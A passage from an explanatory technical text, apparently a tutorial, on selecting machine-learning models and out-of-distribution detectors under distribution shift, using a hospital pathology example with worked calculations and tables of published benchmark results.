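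This refutes the idea that ID accuracy is always a safe guide, but Teney and colleagues say they don't know how often it fails. The first version of their paper covers one dataset and retrains only last layers. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a later version reports exceptions to the strong positive correlation on a fraction of real-world datasets. The finding is also hard to act on. Stopping training earlier might help at the fifth hospital, but the group would need labels from there to find the best moment to stop.

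Wrong labels can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studies training data with both label noise and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. A model can use these features to fit wrong labels, and this can do more harm when the features change. More training data raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when they were. Collecting more slides from the same hospitals may therefore not help.

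### When a shift makes a spurious feature harmful

ERM does well on OOD benchmarks, which is odd if spurious correlations are harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes this to the benchmarks and derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse on the OOD data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. If the correlation only weakens a little, models that use it still do better than models that don't.

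Suppose a slide has two features, cell shape and stain darkness. Cell shape averages +1 for tumour slides and −1 for healthy ones at every hospital. Darkness has the same averages at the four known hospitals, but +*m* and −*m* at the fifth. Both features also have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Model A predicts tumour when the shape value is positive. Model B predicts tumour when the sum of the two values is positive, which is the most accurate rule at the known hospitals. The accuracies at the fifth are

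A: Φ(1) = 84.1%

B: Φ((1 + *m*) / √2)

| Darkness at the fifth hospital | *m* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Somewhat less informative | 0.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Much less informative | 0.2 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
| Reversed | −1 | 84.1 | 50.0 |

The ranking flips when *m* falls below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, well before the correlation reverses. A benchmark with *m* = 0.7 has a spurious feature and a real shift that lowers B's accuracy, but it still ranks B first. That ranking is correct for hospitals with a similar shift and wrong for one where *m* is 0.2.

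The paper audits leading OOD datasets and finds that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests their shifts don't meet the condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article about the research, gives a medical case where the condition matters. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on such images but miss untreated patients.

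The paper recommends benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a useful filter for studying spurious correlations, but although the line disappears when a shift meets the condition, it can also disappear for other reasons, such as differences between random seeds. A benchmark without the line therefore still needs direct checks, like the three validity tests of Bell and colleagues. "Misspecified" also refers only to testing robustness to spurious correlations. For someone whose own shift resembles *m* = 0.7, a benchmark with accuracy on the line leads to the right choice of method.

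### Subsets where better models do worse

A rising line for a whole dataset can also hide examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size *S*. Search for the *S* examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across the models.

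Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example *j* a weight *s*<sub>*j*</sub> between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ (*S* − Σ *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)².

The last term keeps the total weight close to *S*. Salaudeen and colleagues call a correlation below −0.3 an inverse relation. The table shows the largest subsets they found with an inverse relation.

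| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000.

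A search for this pattern might find it in any data, so Salaudeen and colleagues compute the final correlations on models that played no part in the selection. If the selected subsets reflected only chance errors, the pattern should vanish for new models. It remained, even when the new models came from different families of architectures, though it was weaker. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just the hardest examples.

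Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the sizes are easy to misread. Suppose there are 1,000 images:

| Images | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 600 easy ones | 600 | 600 |
| 300 where the stronger model does better | 150 | 240 |
| 100 where it does worse | 60 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 810 | 870 |

Without the middle 300 images, the weaker model gets 660 of 700 right and the stronger one 630. The inverse subset contains 70% of the images, although only 100 images cause the reversal. Likewise, the 77% figure for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

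Wrong labels could also explain the pattern, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples is some evidence against this, but that group could mix mislabelled images with difficult ones that better models classify correctly more often. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested new models on the same examples they had selected, so we can't tell how well the pattern would hold for new patients.

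These subsets are consistent with Wenzel and colleagues, who suggested that such trade-offs may be uncommon unless someone chooses the test set to reveal them. A model with higher ID accuracy can be the better choice for a hospital overall but still do worse on some of its patients. In the X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. The hospital group can check for this by comparing accuracy across the conditions in its own records.

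### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled target data

The fifth hospital may be able to send slides before anyone has time to label them. Several methods use such data to predict how accurate a model will be. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works as follows:

1. Test the model on labelled ID slides. Say it gets 900 of 1,000 right.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 900 of those slides exceed, for example 0.72.
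3. Run the model on 1,000 unlabelled slides from the fifth hospital. If its confidence exceeds 0.72 on 780 of them, the predicted accuracy is 78%.
4. Repeat this for each model, with its own threshold, and choose the model with the highest prediction.

Another approach uses the rate at which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy on the line holds, this agreement rate tends to follow the same line.

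1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ID slides and on slides from the fifth hospital. Say one pair agrees on 93.3% and 84.1%, and another on 84.1% and 69.1%.
2. Fit a line on the probit scale. The rates become 1.5 and 1.0 for one pair, and 1.0 and 0.5 for the other, so the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5.
3. Apply the line to each model's ID accuracy. An accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, which corresponds to 78%.

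In this simple form, the agreement method predicts the size of the loss but still ranks the models by ID accuracy. Versions that also use each model's agreement with the others on the target data can change the ranking.

Both approaches can fail when a spurious correlation changes. In the two-feature example, ATC correctly predicts model A's accuracy, 84.1%. When *m* = 0.2, it predicts 85.3% for model B, whose true accuracy is 80.2%, so choosing by ATC selects the wrong model. When the correlation reverses, ATC correctly ranks A above B, but it still predicts 79.1% for B, whose true accuracy is 50%. Darkness often makes model B confident in an answer, even when that answer is wrong.

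*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true OOD accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations for three of the strongest methods overall. COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the target data with the true labels in the ID validation data.

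| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Office-Home | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

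The methods rank models very well under artificial corruptions, which earlier papers mostly used to test them, but poorly on the three datasets at the bottom. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on those datasets. In CelebA, for example, ERM models confidently classify blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training data are women.

COTT's strong negative correlations probably have a simpler cause. For these three datasets, the target data consist only of the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, so every example has the same label. A perfect model would predict "waterbird" every time. Those predictions don't match the mix of labels in the validation data, so COTT gives the model a poor score.

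This doesn't explain the weak results for ATC and agreement, which don't compare label frequencies. To check the role of spurious correlation, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single classes from PACS, where the data has no strong spurious correlation. Correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88 for ATC and between 0.68 and 0.92 for agreement. That supports their conclusion that spurious correlations play a key part in the failures. The exact figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert are less certain, because the 30 models for each dataset cover only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, with five seeds each.

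ID accuracy is not among the ten methods, so the table can't show whether any of them would choose better than keeping the model with the highest ID accuracy.

### Ranking models without any target data

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, do make that comparison, for a score that needs no target data at all. They give each model 2,000 pairs of images that should produce similar outputs and 2,000 random pairs. For chest X-rays, the matched pairs are successive images of the same patient, and for photographs, they are two images of the same class. The score is

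STAMP = 1 − *D*<sub>matched</sub> / *D*<sub>random</sub>,

where *D* is the average squared difference between a model's outputs for the two images in a pair. If *D* is 0.2 for matched pairs and 1.0 for random ones, STAMP is 0.8. A high score means that the outputs depend mostly on the patient or class and little on how someone took the picture.

Mahbub and Biswas ranked 44 chest X-ray models and compared the rankings with the models' AUROC on four OOD datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

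| Ranking by | VinDr | CheXpert | MIMIC | RSNA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| STAMP | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| ATC | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

STAMP is much better here than the two methods that use target data, but slightly worse than ordinary ID AUROC. A group with labelled ID images therefore has little reason, on this evidence, to replace AUROC with STAMP. Both STAMP and AUROC do badly on RSNA, which tests only for pneumonia, although using only the pneumonia output raised STAMP's correlation to 0.66.

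The case for STAMP is stronger on photographs. Across 27 ImageNet models, a version that first adjusts the models' confidence correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.91 to 0.98 on five datasets. The correlations were still 0.66 to 0.95 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy, so the score adds useful information beyond that accuracy.

None of these datasets isolates a strong spurious correlation as Waterbirds does, and STAMP may not reveal one. A model that looked only at the backgrounds in Waterbirds would still give consistent outputs for most matched pairs. In the two-feature example, the ratio that STAMP estimates, calculated from the values that the models compare with zero, is 0.50 for model A and 0.67 for model B. The ratio favours B whatever happens to the stain at the fifth hospital. Every score that uses only training data has this limit, because it ranks A and B in the same order whether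 *m* is 0.7 or −1, although the right choice differs.

### Labelling a small target sample

With a random sample of labelled slides from the fifth hospital, the group can measure a model's accuracy there directly. It can use ID accuracy and the unlabelled slides to narrow the choice to two or three models, then test those on the sample.

Both models should classify the same slides. Slides that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so only the rest matter. Let *d* be the share of slides that exactly one model gets right, and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of labels needed is about

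*n* = *z*² (*d* − δ²) / δ²,

where *z* depends on how much certainty the group wants. Suppose the models have accuracies of 80% and 77%, so δ = 0.03, and *d* = 0.10. One model is then right alone on 6.5% of slides, and the other on 3.5%. For an 80% chance that the better model comes out ahead, *z* is 0.84, and

*n* = 0.84² × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 78.

A 95% chance requires *z* = 1.645. An 80% chance of passing the one-sided 5% test used earlier to compare methods requires *z* = 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.485.

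| Slides that only one model gets right | Better model ahead, 80% chance | Better model ahead, 95% chance | Passes the 5% test, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 150 | 340 |
| 10% | 80 | 300 | 680 |
| 20% | 160 | 600 | 1,370 |
| 34% (unrelated errors) | 270 | 1,010 | 2,320 |

The last row also gives the number of labels needed if each model is tested on its own separate sample, but the group would then need that many for each model. Testing both models on the same slides saves a lot of labelling when they make similar errors. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever their answers differ, so the group can estimate *d* before labelling anything by measuring how often the models disagree on the unlabelled slides.

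A person who only has to choose a model doesn't need a significant difference. With 80 labels and *d* = 0.10, the group picks the worse model about one time in five and loses 3 points when it does, for an expected regret of 0.6 points. Showing that the difference is significant would take more than eight times as many labels.

These numbers hold only if the slides are independent. Slides from one patient tend to be easy or hard together, so ten slides from each of 30 patients give less information than 300 slides from different patients. If the correlation between slides from the same patient is 0.2, each label gives 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 36% as much information, and the 300 slides give as much information as about 107 independent slides. The group should therefore spread its labels over as many patients as possible.

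## Choosing a detector for out-of-distribution inputs

The hospital group also needs a detector to flag inputs that its model can't classify, such as a stray kidney slide. Choosing a detector from published results is at least as risky as choosing a training method that way, because a detector's performance can vary widely between datasets. In one recent comparison, a popular detector wrongly accepted 2% of out-of-distribution inputs on one dataset and 100% on another.

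### The main scores

Most detectors compute a score from the outputs or features of a trained classifier. The classifier produces a number called a logit, ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>, for each of *K* classes, and the logit is higher when the class fits the input better. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For all the scores below, a higher value means a more familiar input.

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class, max<sub>*c*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*j*</sub>).
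- MaxLogit is the largest logit, max<sub>*c*</sub> ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>.
- Energy combines all the logits, log Σ<sub>*c*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>).
- Mahalanobis distance uses the features *h* that the network computes just before the logits. The score is −min<sub>*c*</sub> (*h* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>), where μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the average of the features for class *c* and *S* is their covariance matrix. A difference of 3 counts as 9 in a direction where features typically vary by 1, but only as 1 where they typically vary by 3.
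- MCM (maximum concept matching) is for models such as CLIP that compare images with text. Each logit is the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". MCM divides the logits by a temperature *T* and takes the largest softmax probability, max<sub>*c*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*).

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing MSP. They trained the same type of network on three datasets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and combined these with other datasets to make 16 ID–OOD pairs. They used no OOD data for tuning. The table gives the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

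| Comparison | All training data | 10% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector won on every pair, but Mahalanobis distance would have been a good default with all the training data. With a tenth of the data, ODIN was the better choice. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. Their network has 512 features, so the matrix contains 131,328 separate values, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. They proposed a detector that avoids the matrix by averaging squared distances to a few images from each class. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs with little data, but on only 4 with the full training set.

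They built two toy datasets to show that such reversals don't depend on details of the training. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both classes and far from the boundary between them. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP gives every OOD point a higher confidence score than every ID point. Its AUROC is 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training example reaches 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary, and MSP reaches 100%. The distance detector reaches only 32.5%, because a few stray training examples lie close to the OOD points while most ID points are spread out. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly in both datasets, so ID accuracy doesn't indicate which detector will work.

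### Forty methods on four benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison, covering about 40 methods on four benchmarks. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each is paired with near-OOD data, which is hard to tell apart from the ID data, and far-OOD data, which is easier. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects count as near-OOD, and digits and textures as far-OOD. Earlier papers had often tuned detectors on the test data, so Zhang and colleagues set aside images for tuning. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the detectors that work with an ordinary trained classifier.

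| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On near-OOD data, KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training examples, ranked first of 20 detectors on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K. ASH, which removes many of the network's activations and rescales the rest, ranked 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis distance, the best detector on most of the 16 pairs, did worse than MSP in every column.

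A poor choice can therefore lower AUROC by 15 points, but ReAct was a safe choice on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet benchmarks. It was never more than 3.6 points behind the best detector of this type, on near or far data. How the classifier is trained also matters. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%.

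Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors can accept familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. All current methods did much worse on this test. A detector with a good published AUROC may therefore still reject the hospital group's usable lymph-node slides because of a new stain.

### How the best detector depends on the model

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the model and the size of the shift separately. They ran 22 scores on convolutional networks (CNNs) trained from scratch in three ways and on vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They used CLIP to measure each OOD dataset's distance from the training data, and divided the datasets into near, mid and far. For each combination, they found the group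 of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

| Inputs to flag | CNNs | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs that the model gets wrong | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near OOD | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | No single family |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

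GEN, like MSP, uses only the class probabilities. CTM, fDBD and NNGuide use the position of an input's features relative to the class averages, the decision boundaries and the training examples, respectively. Kernel PCA error, Residual and ViM measure how much of an input's features lies outside the patterns typical of the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the weights of the last layer line up with those averages. Distances to the class averages and to the boundaries between classes are then informative. The CNNs had collapsed much more than the transformers. Across models, differences in eight measures of collapse correlated with differences in the ranking of scores, with coefficients of 0.37 to 0.70.

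They then tried to predict good detectors from these eight measures alone. Like OOD-Chameleon, which selects training methods, their predictor learns from past results, here from one type of CNN. For each new model, it lists about eight of the 22 scores. On another type of CNN, the best score on the list had 55% to 80% less regret than CTM, the best single choice.

That comparison makes the predictor look better than it is, because the user still has to pick one of the eight. A random list of the same length is a fairer baseline. The predictor's list had 36% less regret than a random list on near and mid data, and 65% less on far data. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models, it was no better than a random list. The approach is therefore useful for narrowing the choice between similar CNNs, but not yet for a hospital group that uses a pretrained transformer.

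### Seventeen datasets and three models

Vision-language models such as CLIP allow detection without training a classifier, since they need only the class names. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 ID datasets to see whether a detector that leads on ImageNet also leads elsewhere. Five of the detectors are the scores defined above. The other two are GL-MCM, which also applies MCM to parts of the image, and NegLabel, which compares the image with unrelated words. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for some of the datasets. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%.

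| ID dataset | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Infograph (infographics) | 90 | 87 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 70 | 17 | 36 |
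| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

The last two rows leave out a dataset of textures because some of its images also appear in the OOD data paired with it. Every detector exceeds 80% on at least one dataset. Choosing NegLabel for its ImageNet result would lead to a regret of 50 points on CIFAR-100 and 70 on MNIST. Mahalanobis distance has the best mean but is no better than guessing on ImageNet-1K.

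Some of these tests are unusually hard or ambiguous. Most of the datasets share one pool of OOD photographs, from which De la Jara and colleagues did not remove classes that also occur in the ID data. If the ID data contain drawings of dogs, a photograph of a dog may count as OOD. Five datasets (both versions of ImageNet, both versions of CIFAR, and MNIST) have stricter tests. On those, MaxLogit never exceeds 75% and GL-MCM never exceeds 68%, so the claim that every detector exceeds 80% somewhere depends on the looser tests. The rankings still conflict on the stricter tests, where four different detectors rank first across the five datasets.

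Changing only the model can also change which detector performs best. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need only the image and the class names. They counted six related datasets as one, which left 13 units. The best detector differed among the three models in 7 of the 13 units. Few of these changes involved near ties. In 33 of the 39 combinations of unit and model, the top detector had a probability above 95% of being the best.

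In five of the seven units, the detector that did best with CLIP had an FPR95 within 6.5 points of the best detector's on both of the other models. The gap was much larger on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. MSP did best there with CLIP, but with PE-Core its FPR95 was 32.5%, compared with 12.4% for MaxLogit.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two signals in the logits:

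level = max<sub>*c*</sub> ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>

sharpness = max<sub>*c*</sub> ℓ<sub>*c*</sub> − mean<sub>*c*</sub> ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>

Level is how well an image matches its best class, and sharpness is how far that match exceeds the average match. The two can rank images differently. Suppose there are three classes and MCM uses a temperature of 1.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
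| Level (MaxLogit) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| MCM | 0.356 | 0.336 |
| Energy | 1.333 | 1.432 |

MaxLogit and Energy score the second image as more familiar, while MCM scores the first as more familiar. Which order is right depends on the classes. If the classes are dog, car and church, a familiar image should match one name much better than the others, as the first image does. If they are three similar warblers, a photograph of any warbler may match all three names well, as the second image does.

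Softmax discards the level because it depends only on differences between logits. Adding a constant γ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount:

exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub> + γ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> + γ) = exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*j*</sub>)

With Energy, the constant remains:

log Σ<sub>*c*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub> + γ) = γ + log Σ<sub>*c*</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>*c*</sub>)

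Adding 0.10 to all three logits of the first image leaves MCM at 0.356 but raises Energy from 1.333 to 1.433. When the temperature *T* is large compared with the differences between logits, MCM is approximately 1/*K* + sharpness/(*KT*), so it ranks images almost exactly by sharpness. Energy is approximately log *K* plus the mean logit plus half the variance of the logits, and CLIP's similarities vary so little that Energy depends mainly on the mean.

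This explains much of the table. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied class names, and an in-distribution photograph usually matches one of them much better than the rest, which favours MCM. Satellite images don't match any one of their class names much better than the others, so MCM is no better than guessing on EuroSAT, while Energy has an FPR95 of 22%. On CUB-200, the level of the similarity scores alone separates birds from other images almost perfectly. MCM discards that level and accepts 23% of the OOD images, compared with 2% for MaxLogit.

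The largest logit equals the mean logit plus the sharpness, so MaxLogit responds to both. That may be why it had the lowest average FPR95 of the five class-name detectors on all three models. It is a reasonable default if testing isn't possible, but on EuroSAT its FPR95 was 33 to 40 points higher than Energy's.

The list of classes affects the result even when the images come from the same source. When De la Jara and colleagues used random subsets of ImageNet's classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. A hospital group that adds tissue types to its model may therefore need a different detector.

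### Why extra words help on ImageNet and hurt on MNIST

A detector can also compare an image with words for things that are not in the ID data. NegLabel takes about 10,000 such words from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. If an image matches these words better than it matches the class names, NegLabel treats it as OOD.

On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by about 13 points compared with MCM. The OOD images in that benchmark show plants, animals and objects, many of which have names in WordNet. NegLabel was about 7 points worse than MCM on CIFAR-100 and about 38 points worse on MNIST. Few WordNet words describe how a handwritten digit differs from a letter or a patch of texture. CLIP also recognises only 38% of the digits, so a familiar digit may match thousands of irrelevant words about as well as its own name.

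NegLabel is supposed to choose words that suit the ID dataset, but it chose almost the same words for each one. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words it chose for other datasets were also in its ImageNet list. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the problem is what WordNet covers, not how NegLabel selects from it. A pathology group would probably need a list of tissues, stains and scanning faults instead of WordNet.

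### Taking the lowest percentile

If different datasets need different signals, one remedy is to use several at once. The Complementary Evidence Guard, which De la Jara and colleagues propose, works with any existing detector:

1. Compute the detector's score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
2. For a new image, compute the same three values and convert each to a percentile among the ID images.
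3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the new score.

An image at the 60th percentile for MCM, the 55th for sharpness and the 3rd for level gets a score of 3, the lowest of the three. One unusual signal is therefore enough to reject the image, whereas an average would hide the low value. The guard's versions of level and sharpness also use parts of the image.

On the five strict datasets, the guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, with ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST weighted equally. All nine detectors tested improved, by 9.3 to 35.9 points. The choice of detector also mattered less, as the gap between the best and worst of the five class-name detectors fell from 29.9 points to 3.3.

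Adding a signal means lowering the threshold for each one, because the user still wants to accept 95% of ID images. The threshold is the 5th percentile with one signal, but about the 1.7th percentile for each of three unrelated signals, since 0.983<sup>3</sup> = 0.95. Each signal therefore catches fewer OOD images, so adding an uninformative one makes the detector worse. De la Jara and colleagues confirmed this by replacing level and sharpness with random noise, which raised MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 54.1%. Adding only the level lowered it to 32.0%, so most of the guard's benefit for MCM comes from restoring the signal that softmax discards.

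The guard is less reliable on other models. In a test with three detectors, nine versions of the three models and five datasets, it raised FPR95 in 55 of 135 cases, by up to 16 points. A gentler version, which gives the original score two thirds of the weight, raised FPR95 in only 14 cases and by at most 1 point, but its average gain was 1.5 points instead of 5.7. De la Jara and colleagues chose that weight after seeing the failures, so this version may do less well on new data.

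The guard also doesn't show which signal is best. On EuroSAT, it lowered MCM's FPR95 from 99.6% to 65.0%, but Energy had an FPR95 of 16.8% without the guard. Adding the guard raised that to 24.1%. The guard still misses any OOD image that looks familiar on all three signals.

### Measuring reliability on a labelled sample

The second remedy is to test several detectors on the new data and rely on those that work. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) apply this to a case close to the hospital group's. They use colorectal tissue, with five tissue types as ID and three others as OOD. The table compares AUROC (%) on photographs and on tissue with the same CLIP model.

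| Detector | Photographs | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98.5 | 43.6 |
| MCM | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| MSP | 87.9 | 29.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 79.6 |

On tissue, the first three detectors do worse than chance, usually rating unknown tissue types as more familiar than known ones. A group that chose its detector based on the photograph results would get warnings mostly about slides of known tissue types.

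SABRE has a pool of nine detectors and a budget of three per image. One language model chooses which detector to run next, and a second summarises the results so far. A third handles calibration, which gives each detector a weight based on its AUROC *A* on a small labelled sample from the new domain:

*w* = max(0, 2*A* − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with 0.31 gets zero. The final score is the weighted average of the detectors that SABRE ran. The next table shows the results on tissue, measured on separate test images.

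| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6 |
| All nine, calibrated weights | 9.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice, calibrated weights | 2.3 | 76.6 |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3 |
| Best single detector | 1.0 | 79.9 |

Choosing detectors at random works as well as using a language model to choose them, so the benefit comes from the calibrated weights. Wisell and Sekeh acknowledge this and say the selection mainly saves computation.

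Picking whichever single detector does best on the labelled sample may work as well as SABRE, and it needs only one detector per image and no language models. Wisell and Sekeh note that a user can't know the best single detector in advance, but the labelled sample gives a good indication. With 75 ID and 75 OOD images, an AUROC of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. That is too large to separate Mahalanobis distance from the four similar detectors in the pool, but easily small enough to rule out MCM. Those five detectors all scored between 75% and 80% on tissue, so choosing any of them should give about the same result as SABRE.

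SABRE needs OOD examples from the new domain, but not many. Its AUROC was 78.1% with 50 labelled images and 75.7% with 250, a difference that is probably noise. No selection method can help when every detector in the pool fails. On gastric tissue, the best detector had an AUROC of 52.1%, and SABRE reached 51.4%. A better model can matter more than the choice of detector. With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions, the best single detector on the colorectal tissue reached an AUROC of 93.6%.

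### Revalidating on each new domain

De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting detectors whenever the ID data or the model changes. Unlabelled ID images are enough to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Measuring how many OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts also requires OOD examples.

Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 lymph-node slides that it didn't use for training, and collects 100 kidney slides and 100 badly blurred scans. It finds these FPR95 values:

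| Detector | Kidney slides | Blurred scans |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 62% | 20% |
| Energy | 25% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 34% |

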